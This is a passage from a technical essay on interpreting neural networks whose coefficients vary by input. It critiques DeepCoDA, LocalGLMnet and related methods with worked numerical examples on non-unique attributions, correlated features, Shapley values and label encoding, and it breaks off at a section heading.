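| 2 | −2.98 | 2.45 | −7.3 | −15.6 |
| 3 | −4.64 | −1.90 | 8.8 | −3.6 |
| 4 | 5.79 | 1.28 | 7.4 | −1.1 |
| 5 | −1.76 | −0.06 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| **Score** | | | **9.5** | **−16.5** |

The model correctly predicts disease for patient 13 and no disease for patient 26. Log-contrast 2 determines patient 26's prediction almost by itself. It also counts against disease for patient 13, but log-contrasts 3 and 4 together add 16.2 and outweigh it.

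Quinn and colleagues describe the coefficients as a kind of personalised importance score. This is misleading here because patient 13's largest coefficient belongs to log-contrast 2, while log-contrast 3 makes the largest contribution. When they discuss the two patients, they rightly compare contributions.

These scores are also extreme. If the final step is the usual logistic function, a score of 9.5 corresponds to a 99.99% probability of disease, and −16.5 to about one in 15 million. A study of 220 people cannot support that much certainty. Both patients were in the training data, so the large contributions may partly reflect overfitting.

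### From log-contrasts back to bacteria

A doctor would next want to know which bacteria produced the 8.8 from log-contrast 3. Bacteria with positive weights form the numerator of a log-contrast, and those with negative weights form the denominator. In log-contrast 3, *Gordonibacter pamelaeae* has the most influence in the numerator and *Bacteroides cellulosilyticus* in the denominator. Quinn and colleagues take a negative value, such as patient 13's −4.64, to mean that the bacteria in the denominator outweigh those in the numerator. This reading is reliable only if the constant β_0b is small, because a large constant could change the sign.

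The two named species may also account for little of the value. Despite the penalty on the weights, some log-contrasts contained 144 of the 153 bacteria. Patient 13 could have more *Gordonibacter pamelaeae* than *Bacteroides cellulosilyticus* and still have a negative value because of the other bacteria. Quinn and colleagues would prefer simpler log-contrasts, but note that the weights are uneven, so the most prominent bacteria can summarize each one. Recomputing a patient's score with only those bacteria would show how much the summary leaves out.

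The same species can appear in all five log-contrasts, sometimes in the numerator and sometimes in the denominator. To find its overall coefficient for one patient, a reader has to combine them:

γ_d = w_1·β_d1 + … + w_5·β_d5

Apart from the constants, the score is then the sum of γ_d·log x_d over all the bacteria. The weights in each log-contrast add up to zero, so the γ_d also add up to zero. For any one patient, the whole model is therefore a single large log-contrast.

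As a result, no single bacterium has a contribution of its own. Writing the shares as percentages instead of fractions adds log 100, or 4.6, to every logarithm. A bacterium with γ_d = 0.5 would then contribute 2.3 more than before, although nothing about the patient had changed. Other bacteria would contribute less, so the score would stay the same. A doctor can therefore say that one group of bacteria raised the score relative to another, but not how much *Gordonibacter pamelaeae* added by itself.

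Gordon-Rodriguez, Quinn and Cunningham developed a method with much simpler features in *Learning sparse log-ratios for high-throughput sequencing data*. It gives all the bacteria in a ratio equal weight and usually includes fewer than ten, which makes the ratio far easier for a doctor to check than one with 144. It adds the ratios one at a time, so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. When they trained it on ten different splits of Crohn's disease data, it selected many of the same bacteria each time.

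### Three patterns in the coefficients

Quinn and colleagues also looked for patterns across all 220 people by comparing the coefficients with the values of the log-contrasts. If a coefficient is about the same for everyone, its log-contrast has a linear effect. If the coefficient changes with the value of its own log-contrast, the effect is curved. If it changes with the value of another log-contrast, the two log-contrasts interact.

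They give log-contrast 4 as an example of a curve, with a contribution of roughly z_4² because its coefficient rises with its value. Patient 13 fits this pattern, with a high value (5.79) and a positive coefficient (1.28). If the coefficient is proportional to the value, it equals 0.22·z_4, and the contribution is 0.22·z_4². Raising the value by 1 would then raise the contribution from 7.4 to 10.2, an increase of 2.8, which is more than twice the 1.28 expected from the coefficient alone. Because a square is never negative, a strongly negative value of log-contrast 4 would also count towards disease.

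They use log-contrast 5 as an example of an interaction. Its coefficient is strongly correlated with the value of log-contrast 3, and they conclude that its contribution is roughly z_3·z_5. For patient 13, this product is (−4.64) × (−1.76) = 8.2, but the actual contribution is only 0.1 because the coefficient is −0.06 rather than about −4.64.

A correlation doesn't determine the scale, so the coefficient could be a small fraction of z_3. But to match patient 13, the fraction would have to be so small that patient 26's contribution of 1.8 would require z_3·z_5 to be about 100 or more, even allowing for rounding. Both values would need to be around 10, far larger than any of patient 13's.

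More likely, the coefficient also includes a constant, w_5 = a + b·z_3, and the two parts nearly cancel for patient 13. The contribution is then a·z_5 + b·z_3·z_5, which combines an effect of log-contrast 5 alone with an interaction. The simple product is clearly not the whole formula, although one patient can't disprove a correlation across 220 people.

The supplement to the study describes a different interaction, in which the coefficient of log-contrast 3 depends on the value of log-contrast 2. Patient 13 is consistent with this, since both numbers are negative (−1.90 and −2.98), though two signs often agree by chance. The model could also assign the same product to the other log-contrast, so the interaction doesn't belong to either one alone.

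All these patterns come from one model, one dataset and the people the model was trained on. As a stricter check, researchers could train DeepCoDA on only the Boston group and see whether its coefficients follow the same patterns in the Dutch group. Franzosa and colleagues split the data this way to test random forests, which had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.89 in the Dutch group, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 within the Boston group.

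Quinn and colleagues also did not test whether the explanations are faithful. For patient 13, subtracting log-contrast 3's contribution of 8.8 from the score leaves 0.7, which suggests that the model would still predict disease without it if the other four coefficients stayed the same. But they could change when the value of log-contrast 3 does, so the model would have to be run again with that value set to zero to see what it predicts.

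## Reading coefficients across many cases: uniform, nonlinear or interacting

Quinn and colleagues compared DeepCoDA's coefficients with the log-contrast values across 220 people and found three patterns. Derivatives give a more exact test that works for any network of this form. The derivative ∂θ_j/∂x_k is the rate at which feature j's coefficient changes when feature k changes and the other inputs stay fixed.

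### The derivative test

Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, use these derivatives to read a network they designed for tabular data such as insurance records. For each term θ_j(x)·x_j, they look at which inputs change the coefficient:

- If no input changes θ_j, the term is a straight line, as in ordinary regression.
- If only x_j changes θ_j, the term is a curve in x_j, as in an additive model.
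- If another feature x_k changes θ_j, the two features interact.

The test needs many cases, because a derivative can be zero for one patient and large for another. Developers can compute the derivatives from the trained network without retraining it. A yes-or-no feature has no derivative, but a developer can switch it from 0 to 1 and see which coefficients change. Testing larger changes also suits TICL³, Eisenberg and colleagues' method, because its coefficients can jump when a different patient enters the group of 400 similar ones.

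### A worked example with four features

Suppose that a model's score is

f = 2·x₁ + x₂² + x₃·x₄

and that the network has learned the coefficients θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = x₂, θ₃ = x₄ and θ₄ = 0. It could have credited the product to x₄ instead, but here x₃ gets all of it. For three patients, the table shows each coefficient times the feature's value, and the resulting contribution:

| | Patient C | Patient D | Patient E |
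|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × (−2) = −4 |
| x₂ | 2 × 2 = 4 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| x₃ | 3 × 1 = 3 | (−2) × 1 = −2 | (−1) × 2 = −2 |
| x₄ | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 × (−2) = 0 | 0 × (−1) = 0 |
| **Score** | **9** | **5** | **3** |

With several hundred such patients, a developer could plot each coefficient against its own feature. The plot for x₁ would be a flat line at 2. The plot for x₂ would be a rising line through the origin, and plotting the contributions instead would give a parabola. The plot for x₃ would be a cloud, because patients with the same x₃ can have different coefficients. For example, patients C and D both have x₃ = 1, but their coefficients are 3 and −2. Plotting the same coefficients against x₄ would give a straight line, which identifies x₄ as the interacting feature. The derivatives show the same dependencies, since ∂θ₂/∂x₂ and ∂θ₃/∂x₄ are 1 and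 the other 14 are zero.

x₄ affects the score, even though its plot would be a flat line at zero. Raising patient C's x₄ from 3 to 4 raises the coefficient of x₃, which raises the score from 9 to 10. To find out what a feature does, a developer therefore has to check whether it changes the coefficients of other features, as well as how its own coefficient behaves.

### LocalGLMnet on data with a known answer

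In LocalGLMnet, a coefficient network reads all the features and outputs one coefficient for each. The intercept is the same for every case, and the training loss has no gradient-matching penalty. Richman and Wüthrich first tested the network on artificial data with eight features, in which the expected outcome is

½·x₁ − ¼·x₂² + ½·|x₃|·sin(2x₃) + ½·x₄·x₅ + ⅛·x₅²·x₆

The last two features, x₇ and x₈, have no effect, but x₈ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₂. Because the outcomes include random noise, even the true formula has a mean squared error of about 1. After training on 100,000 cases, LocalGLMnet had an error of 1.005 on another 100,000, compared with 1.527 for a linear regression.

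The coefficients also matched the formula well. The coefficient of x₁ stayed close to ½, and those of x₇ and x₈ stayed close to zero. The coefficient of x₂ changed only with x₂ and at a constant rate, which indicates a squared term. The derivative for x₃ followed a wave. The coefficient of x₄ changed steadily with x₅, and the coefficient of x₅ changed steadily with x₄, so the network had split their product between the two coefficients. The coefficient of x₅ also changed with x₆.

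These were favourable conditions, with plenty of data and almost no correlation between features. DeepCoDA had far fewer cases, and its log-contrasts overlap.

### Telling small coefficients from noise

The coefficient of x₇ should have been exactly zero, but it varied between cases with a standard deviation of 0.046. Classical regression has formulas for the expected size of such chance fluctuations, but Richman and Wüthrich can't use them because they stop training early to avoid overfitting.

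Instead, they add a column of random numbers to the data, scale it like the other features and train the network with it. The standard deviation s of the random column's coefficient shows how much a useless feature's coefficient varies. About 99.9% of a useless feature's coefficients should lie within ±3.29·s, so a feature stays in the model if clearly fewer of its coefficients do. In the artificial data, x₇ could serve as the random column, which gave a range of ±0.15. Of the other seven features, only x₈ had coefficients that stayed within this range.

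The value of s describes the variation within one trained network, so it doesn't show how much retraining the network from different starting weights would change the coefficients. The test also covers only a feature's own coefficient, so it would wrongly discard x₄ in the four-feature example. Richman and Wüthrich guard against this by retraining without the discarded features and checking that the error on new data doesn't rise. Their later paper, *LASSO regularization within the LocalGLMnet architecture* (2022), adds a LASSO penalty, a standard way to shrink unneeded coefficients to exactly zero.

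### Car insurance claims in France

Richman and Wüthrich also used LocalGLMnet to predict how many claims French drivers would make, training it on 610,206 records and testing it on 67,801. They added two random columns with differently shaped distributions. The coefficients of the two columns had similar standard deviations (0.052 and 0.048), so the choice of distribution hardly mattered.

Five features clearly stood out from the noise: population density, driver's age, vehicle's age, fuel type and bonus-malus level. The bonus-malus level reflects a driver's record, starting at 100 and falling with every accident-free year.

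The results for area code and vehicle power were less clear, with 97.1% and 98.1% of their coefficients inside the range. Both are below 99.9%, so the test, applied strictly, would keep both features. Richman and Wüthrich dropped them anyway, partly because population density almost determines the area code. The error on new data fell slightly. Compared with predicting the same claim rate for everyone, the smaller model improved about 98% as much as an ordinary neural network did.

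According to the derivatives, the bonus-malus level and the driver's age both have strongly curved effects, and the strongest interaction is between these two. Population density has an almost linear effect but also interacts with the bonus-malus level.

Vehicle brand and region are categories, so each brand and each region has its own column, with a value of 1 for cars in that category and 0 for all others. Among cars of one brand, that value is always 1, so the brand's coefficient equals its contribution, and any variation in the coefficient must come from other features. A wide spread indicates an interaction but doesn't show which other feature is involved.

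*A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) describes a similar model that computes its coefficients with decision trees instead of a neural network. On simulated and real data, the model was about as accurate as LocalGLMnet and found a similar structure. This suggests that the patterns don't depend on using a neural network.

### Why a coefficient is not the effect of a small change

The derivative test identifies the shape of an effect, but people can still mistake the coefficient for the slope. Patient C's coefficient for x₂ is half the true slope, as in the earlier z² example.

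Even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading. In the artificial data, the true coefficient of x₃ is ½·sin(2x₃) when x₃ is positive. At x₃ = 1.2 the coefficient is 0.34, but the slope is −0.55, so a small increase in x₃ lowers the outcome. The positive contribution is still correct in that the outcome is higher than it would be at x₃ = 0. But a doctor who reduced x₃ slightly to lower the outcome would raise it instead.

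If the intercept is fixed, a developer can calculate the true slope from the test's derivatives, using the same product rule as for the gradient-matching penalty. If the intercept varies between cases, the developer has to test it too. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, trained a network with a varying intercept on data that followed 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂. Its predictions were almost as accurate as the noise allowed. In one arbitrarily chosen case, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90, but the coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009. The intercept had accounted for both effects, making the features seem irrelevant.

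As a remedy, Hammer and colleagues use each case's coefficients and intercept to predict the model's output at nearby points, and penalise the errors. With this penalty, the coefficients for the same case were 0.66 and 0.91, and the model's predictions were about as accurate as before. A different type of coefficient network gave coefficients of 0.49 and 0.70 even without the penalty, so the intercept doesn't always absorb the effects completely.

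When the coefficients match the slopes, they correctly show the effect of a small change, but the contributions no longer show how much each feature added. In this example, the exact slopes are 1 + x₂ and 1 + x₁, so the two contributions add up to x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂. This counts the product twice, and the intercept has to be −x₁·x₂ to correct for it.

### False interactions between correlated features

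Quinn and colleagues used canonical correlation to look for interactions. It finds a weighted sum of the coefficients and a weighted sum of the features that correlate as strongly as possible across patients. It can quickly search many pairs at once, and they concluded from it that the coefficient of log-contrast 5 depends on log-contrast 3. But a correlation shows only that two quantities go together in the data, not which input the coefficient network responds to.

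In Richman and Wüthrich's artificial data, for example, the true coefficient of x₂ is −¼·x₂, which depends on no other feature. But x₂ and x₈ have a correlation of 0.5, so the coefficient has a correlation of −0.5 with x₈. A scatter plot of the coefficient against x₈ would show a sloping cloud, as if the two features interacted, even though changing x₈ alone would not change the coefficient.

Correlation can also miss an interaction. If a network credited ⅛·x₅²·x₆ to x₆, the coefficient of x₆ would be ⅛·x₅². High and low values of x₅ would both raise it, so its correlation with x₅ would be zero.

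One could check this directly in DeepCoDA by changing the value of log-contrast 3, keeping the other four fixed, and seeing whether the coefficient of log-contrast 5 changes. This would be easy because the coefficient network has only five inputs.

Richman and Wüthrich come close to the same mistake with the insurance data. They note that young drivers have high bonus-malus levels and take this to imply that age and bonus-malus level interact. It doesn't, because two features can be closely related and still have separate effects. But they then check the derivatives, which do show an interaction.

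Changing one input at a time can create cases that don't exist. For example, drivers need years without an accident to reach the lowest bonus-malus level, so no 18-year-old has it. The network will still output coefficients for an 18-year-old at that level, but no training data support them. Small changes stay closer to real cases, but if two features almost always change together, the data contain little information about what happens when only one changes. The test then still describes the network correctly, though the network may be wrong about drivers.

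### What averages hide

To rank the features by importance, Richman and Wüthrich put them on the same scale and average the absolute values of each feature's coefficients.

In the four-feature example, this average is 2 for x₁, x₂ and x₃, even though x₁ has a linear effect, x₂ has a curved one and x₃ interacts with another feature. The average is zero for x₄, but x₄ affects every patient's score. Averaging without absolute values would be worse, because the coefficients of x₃ (3, −2 and −1) would average to zero and x₃ would seem to have no effect, although it matters for all three patients.

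Averaging the derivatives can hide an interaction too. Richman and Wüthrich summarise the derivatives of each coefficient θ_j by drawing a smooth curve through them, which in effect averages over cases with similar values of x_j. In the artificial data, the curves for the coefficient of x₆ were flat, and they concluded that the network had already captured the term ⅛·x₅²·x₆ through x₅. But the coefficient of x₆ was clearly nonzero and varied among cases with similar values of x₆, so the network probably captured part of the term through x₆. If the coefficient of x₆ contains a multiple of x₅², its derivative with respect to x₅ is a multiple of x₅, which is positive for half of the cases and negative for the other half, so the average is zero. Averaging the absolute values of the derivatives would reveal the interaction.

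### Inferring which time series drive which

Researchers can also use these coefficients to study how several quantities influence each other over time. One series Granger-causes another if its past values help predict the other's future, beyond what the other series' own past already shows. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, predict all the series together from their recent values:

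x_t = Σ_k Ψ_k(x_{t−k})·x_{t−k} + noise

Here x_t lists the values of all the series at time t, and Ψ_k is a table of coefficients for the values k steps earlier. The entry in row i and column j multiplies the earlier value of series j in the prediction of series i. The tables are fixed in the classical version, but here a neural network computes them from the earlier values.

To decide whether series j drives series i, Marcinkevičs and Vogt take the median over time of the coefficient's absolute value at each time lag. The largest of these medians measures the strength of the connection. To choose a cut-off that separates real connections from noise, they train a second model on the same data in reverse order. Reversing time should also reverse the direction of each connection, so they pick the cut-off at which the two models' results agree best after allowing for this reversal.

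The tests used simulated data, for which the true connections are known. The simulations included Lorenz 96 (a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere), brain scans, and populations of predators and prey. The method was about as good as several strong alternatives at finding the connections. It was better at identifying whether each connection was positive or negative, for example that more predators mean fewer prey. The coefficients also show how an influence changes over time.

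The median can miss an influence that is present less than half the time. If a drug affects a patient's heart rate for only an hour after each daily dose, the median coefficient could be close to zero. The method could also miss a series that acts only by changing another series' coefficient, as x₄ does in the four-feature example.

Even a correctly identified connection may not be causal in the everyday sense. If an unmeasured series drives two others and affects one sooner, the series affected first helps predict the second, but changing the first would not affect the second.

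## Why one prediction allows many sets of coefficients

In the four-feature example, the network could have assigned x₃·x₄ to either x₃ or x₄ without changing any prediction. Every network of this form could likewise make the same predictions with different coefficients, because many sets of terms add up to the same score.

### One product, three explanations

Take the score f = x₁·x₂ and a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, which scores 6. Three networks could compute it like this:

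| Coefficients | Coefficients at (2, 3) | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₂, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| (0, x₁) | (0, 2) | 0 | 6 |
| (½·x₂, ½·x₁) | (1.5, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The three networks give the same score in every possible case, but the first explanation attributes it to x₁, the second to x₂ and the third to both equally. In the car insurance data, "the weight of the bonus-malus level depends on the driver's age" could therefore just as well be written as "the weight of the driver's age depends on the bonus-malus level".

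Adding a vector v(x) to the coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged as long as v(x)·x = 0. With two features, v(x) can be any multiple of (x₂, −x₁), and the multiple can differ from case to case. For x = (2, 3), adding 100 times (3, −2) to the coefficients (3, 0) gives (303, −200). The contributions are then 606 and −600, which still add up to 6, so the sum doesn't determine the contributions' signs. With 20 features, the coefficients can move in 19 independent directions for each case. If the intercept can also vary from case to case, any coefficients can give the same prediction.

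This freedom can also make features appear to interact when they don't. Suppose the score is 2·x₁ and x₂ has no effect. The coefficients (2 + x₂, −x₁) give the contributions 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂ and −x₁·x₂, which add up to 2·x₁. The derivative test would indicate an interaction, because each coefficient depends on the other feature. A developer can avoid this mistake by testing the score instead of the coefficients. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how much the slope for x₁ changes when x₂ changes. It is 0 for 2·x₁ and 1 for x₁·x₂, however the network divides the score between the features. The model's predictions therefore determine whether two features interact, but not which feature should get the credit.

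Richman and Wüthrich acknowledge part of this problem. They note that if the coefficient of x₁ were x₂/x₁, its contribution would be x₂, which is a different feature. They saw no sign of this in their tests and think the form of the model makes training less likely to produce it. That is plausible, because such a coefficient would become very large whenever x₁ was close to zero. But that reason doesn't apply to the vectors above, which involve no division.

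Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that a post-hoc method may find many ways to distribute importance among overlapping features, although only one matches the model's "true attributions". They are right about a single trained network, which multiplies its features by one particular set of coefficients. However, another network can make identical predictions with a different set. The coefficients therefore show how one network calculates its predictions, but may show little about the relationship it has learned.

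The Uganda study largely avoids this problem because its coefficients depend only on satellite images. An image's coefficients are therefore the same for every set of survey answers that could accompany it. If those answers can vary freely, adding any nonzero vector to the coefficients would change the prediction for some set of answers.

### What the gradient-matching penalty selects

The penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced compares the coefficients with the true slopes, so it might seem to settle the matter. For f = x₁·x₂, the slopes are (x₂, x₁). Consider the coefficients

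θ = (a·x₂, (1 − a)·x₁)

where a is the share of the product that goes to x₁. They miss the slopes by (1 − a)·x₂ and a·x₁, so the average squared penalty is

(1 − a)²·E[x₂²] + a²·E[x₁²]

where E stands for the average over all cases. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero shows that the penalty is smallest at

a = E[x₂²] / (E[x₁²] + E[x₂²])

If both features have the same average square, a is 0.5 and they share the product equally. Suppose x₁ is a walking distance in hundreds of metres. Recording it in metres instead makes E[x₁²] 10,000 times larger, and a falls from 0.5 to about 0.0001. Walking distance loses almost all its credit, although the rescaled model makes the same predictions.

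Developers can remove the effect of units by standardising the features to a mean of zero and the same spread. The product of two features is then split equally between them, but this split results from the scaling and is not evidence that the two features matter equally.

### The choice of zero

A contribution also depends on where the scale of a feature starts, which is why SHAP and the fixed risk score credited A's age with different amounts. In the readmission example with varying coefficients, patients A and B both walked 300 metres. Suppose the average patient walks 400 metres, and someone measures the distance from this average instead of from zero:

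| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for walking distance | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Contribution, measured from 0 metres | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Contribution, measured from 400 metres | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Intercept, measured from 0 metres | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Intercept, measured from 400 metres | −4.4 | −2.8 |

The scores are still −2.2 and 0.0, but walking now raises both instead of lowering them. A's walking lowers the predicted risk compared with not walking, but raises it compared with walking an average distance.

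If the coefficient were fixed at −0.4, the change of origin would add −1.6 to every patient's intercept, and a reader could ignore it. Because the coefficients vary, it adds −2.4 to A's intercept and −0.8 to B's. Part of the difference between the two patients is then in the intercept and isn't attributed to any feature. The same happens in TICL³, because Eisenberg and colleagues measure contributions from the training average.

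The choice of zero is also why Richman and Wüthrich gave every vehicle brand its own column. Statisticians usually leave out the column for one reference brand, so cars of that brand have zeros in all the brand columns. The brand would then always contribute zero for those cars, even if the brand's effect depended on the driver.

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (2024), interpret a feature's contribution as the change in the score from removing that feature. They standardise the features and remove one by setting it to zero, its average. As with patient 13's log-contrasts, this interpretation holds only if the other coefficients stay the same. With the coefficients (½·x₂, ½·x₁), x₁ contributes 3 at (2, 3), but setting it to zero also reduces the coefficient of x₂ to zero, so the score falls by 6.

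### Correlated features

The alternatives so far give the same score for every possible case, but correlated features add others that agree only on the cases that occur in practice. If two columns of a table are identical, the coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99) all give the same predictions. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) compares two standard penalties in this situation. Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, assigns all the importance to one column. Ridge regression, which penalises their squares, divides it equally, and nothing in the data favours either answer.

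Real features are rarely identical, but the data may still contain too little information to separate them. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) gives an artificial example in which three features directly affect the outcome, and a fourth, which has no direct effect, almost entirely determines one of the three. Neural additive models with the three correct features had an average test error of 0.528. Replacing the determined feature with the fourth raised the error only to 0.539. The errors varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so a developer who trained each model once could easily choose the wrong one.

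*Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) proves that if a feature in an additive model is independent of all the others, its learned curve approaches the true curve as the data grow, apart from a constant. This guarantee requires each curve to depend on only one feature. In a self-explaining network, a coefficient can depend on every feature, so x₁·x₂ can be split between the two features' terms in many ways, even when x₁ and x₂ are independent.

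### How far equally accurate models disagree

Retraining a network from new random weights usually produces a different model with similar accuracy. Researchers call the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks in groups of 100 and changed one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They then applied four post-hoc explanation methods and compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input.

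According to these methods, networks with similar accuracy often based the same prediction on different features. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement about the top features. On images, the three sources of disagreement had more similar effects. Having more models of near-equal accuracy didn't necessarily mean more disagreement, so a developer has to measure the disagreement between explanations directly.

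Explanations differ even more between models of different types. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same prediction, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the two models' SHAP values ranked the features very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5. The rankings were much more similar for models of the same type than for, say, a linear model and a tree-based one. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between the models, because two models can predict the same class with quite different scores.

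Even models with fixed coefficients have this problem. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that use gene activity to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, one for each combination of 100 splits of the patients into training and test groups and 100 strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits with a strong penalty, but in none with a weak one. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits with a strong penalty and 87 with a weak one.

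These three studies examined ordinary models, not networks with input-dependent coefficients. Such networks have the same sources of variation, and their terms can also be rearranged without changing any prediction. Their coefficients therefore probably vary at least as much, unless the design restricts them. A hospital that retrains its model every year might find that a patient's main risk factor has changed even though the patient and the prediction are the same. To find out how likely this is, developers could train several networks and compare their coefficients for the same patients.

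### Fewer or smaller coefficients

One remedy is to choose the simplest coefficients that give the right score. Kadra and colleagues, for example, add a lasso-style penalty on the coefficients. Of all the pairs that give 6 at (2, 3), (0, 2) has the smallest total size, because the larger feature value needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same score. At (3, 2), the smallest pair is (2, 0). If the penalty alone determined the coefficients, all the credit would switch from x₂ to x₁ as soon as x₁ exceeded x₂.

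Which input the penalty selects again depends on the units. If someone records x₂ in units ten times as large, its value is 0.3 instead of 3, and it would need a coefficient of 20 to produce the score on its own. The penalty would then select x₁, which needs a coefficient of only 3. Penalising the squares of the coefficients instead gives coefficients of about 0.92 and 1.38 in the original units, so x₁ contributes 1.8 and x₂ contributes 4.2.

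Preferring few or small coefficients is therefore a choice, though it can be a sensible one because short explanations are easier to read. If a model trained without a feature is still accurate, then accurate prediction doesn't require that feature. But an earlier model trained with the feature may still have used it.

### A shared linear part with a correction

Another remedy is to split each coefficient into a part β that is the same for every case and a small correction δ(x) for each case, as TICL³ does with its shared and local models. This split also needs a rule, because adding 0.1 to β and subtracting 0.1 from every correction leaves the coefficients unchanged.

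*LiD-GLM* (2026) describes a deep version of a generalized linear model with a similar division, and warns that the nonlinear correction can absorb or cancel the shared linear coefficients. Training starts from a fitted linear model with the correction set to zero, which reduces the problem. After training, a further step moves any part of the correction that is linear in the features into the shared coefficients, without changing the predictions.

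The shared part then becomes, in effect, the best linear approximation to the model's own scores on that dataset, so it depends on both the model and the cases in the dataset. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, with means 1 and 2. The best linear approximation to x₁·x₂ is then 2·x₁ + x₂ − 2, which gives 5 at (2, 3), where the product is 6. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction between the two features, and this step doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

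### Main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA gives the interaction a term of its own. It writes the score as a constant, a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair and further terms for larger groups. Zhang and colleagues explain why this needs a rule too: a constant can move from one curve to another, and a surface can absorb the curves of its two features. The usual rule is that every term must average to zero over each of its features. With averages of 1 and 2, this gives

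x₁·x₂ = 2 + 2·(x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 2) + (x₁ − 1)·(x₂ − 2)

At (2, 3), the four terms are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The last term belongs to the pair of features, so nobody has to assign it to one of them.

For a given population with independent features, these terms depend only on the model's scores, so two networks that make identical predictions have identical terms even if their coefficients differ. But the terms also depend on which population is chosen. If the features averaged 2 and 3 instead, the same case would have a constant of 6 and every other term would be zero.

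Zhang and colleagues point out that the rule no longer determines the curves when features are correlated. They also tested an additional penalty that makes the curves uncorrelated with one another, but the curves still depended on each other in nonlinear ways. Self-explaining networks have a further difficulty because they output one coefficient per feature and none for pairs of features. A developer would have to compute the terms after training, which would make them a post-hoc explanation.

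### Averaging over models

Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models rather than one. Researchers often average the explanations instead, hoping the differences will cancel out. Averaging the coefficients (3, 0) and (0, 2) gives (1.5, 1), which splits the prediction equally between the two features, although neither network did so.

If a hospital averages the two networks' scores as well as their coefficients, the averaged coefficients are exactly the ones that produce its predictions. But if it makes predictions with only one network and publishes the averaged coefficients, it is explaining a model it doesn't use.

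Bensmail tested how averaging affects gene lists by simulating 50 researchers, who each averaged models over a range of penalty strengths and reported the top 50 genes. On average, a list shared 41 genes with the most similar single model, but which model that was depended largely on the centre of the researcher's range. None of the lists included HMGCS2. Forty-three lists combined genes from the strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any of the models they came from.

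The result was worse when Bensmail reconstructed a published study and refitted its model to 20 resamples of the data. The model most similar to the averaged list contained only 23 of its 50 genes, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 models.

Averaging the coefficients across networks can reduce random variation, but someone still has to choose which networks to include. The spread of the coefficients is more informative than the average alone. If walking distance raises a patient's score in half the networks and lowers it in the others, the doctor should know that.

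### Shapley values as a fixed convention

Shapley values divide the credit for an interaction equally among the features involved. In the earlier example, the two features are independent and average 1 and 2. If we know neither value, the expected score is 2. It is 4 if we know only that x₁ = 2, 3 if we know only that x₂ = 3, and 6 if we know both. Learning x₁ therefore adds 2 if we learn it first and 3 if we learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for x₂. Each Shapley value equals the feature's main effect from functional ANOVA plus half of the interaction.

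The rules in this and the preceding sections divide the same score of 6 in different ways:

| Rule | Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest absolute coefficients | 0 | 0 | 6 | – |
| Smallest squared coefficients | 0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | – |
| Functional ANOVA, averages 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, averages 1 and 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Shapley values, unknown features set to zero | 0 | 3 | 3 | – |

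Shapley values depend on the model's scores, not its coefficients, so two networks that make identical predictions get identical values. The values also don't change with the units. But Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that Shapley values are unique only after someone has specified how to fill in the unknown features, which the paper calls "a modeling decision". The last two rows of the table differ only in that decision.

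Software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample of cases, which adds more variation. In a credit example from Hwang and colleagues, SHAP was run twice on the same trained model and the same applicant, and the two lists of top three features shared no features. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than resampling for SHAP on small datasets, and less on large ones. A model with few features can avoid the sampling. DeepCoDA has only five log-contrasts, which form 32 combinations, so computing exact values for one patient against all 220 people in its worked example would take about 7,000 quick evaluations.

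Shapley values therefore describe how the model's output responds to the two features under a chosen convention, but a self-explaining network doesn't use them to make its prediction. Its coefficients describe the arithmetic it does use. For example, the network with coefficients (3, 0) adds 6 for x₁ and nothing for x₂, although its Shapley values relative to zero are 3 and 3.

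## How coefficients can carry the answer and hide its source

Both features affect the score in x₁·x₂, however the network divides the credit between them. Coefficients can mislead more seriously by giving all the credit to a feature that contains no information. This can happen because the coefficient network reads every input, while the explanation shows only the final multiplication. If the coefficient network computes the answer, it can output whatever coefficients turn the available feature values into that answer. This is called label encoding. The coefficients contain the answer, but the features in the explanation don't show which inputs it came from.

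### An example with two features

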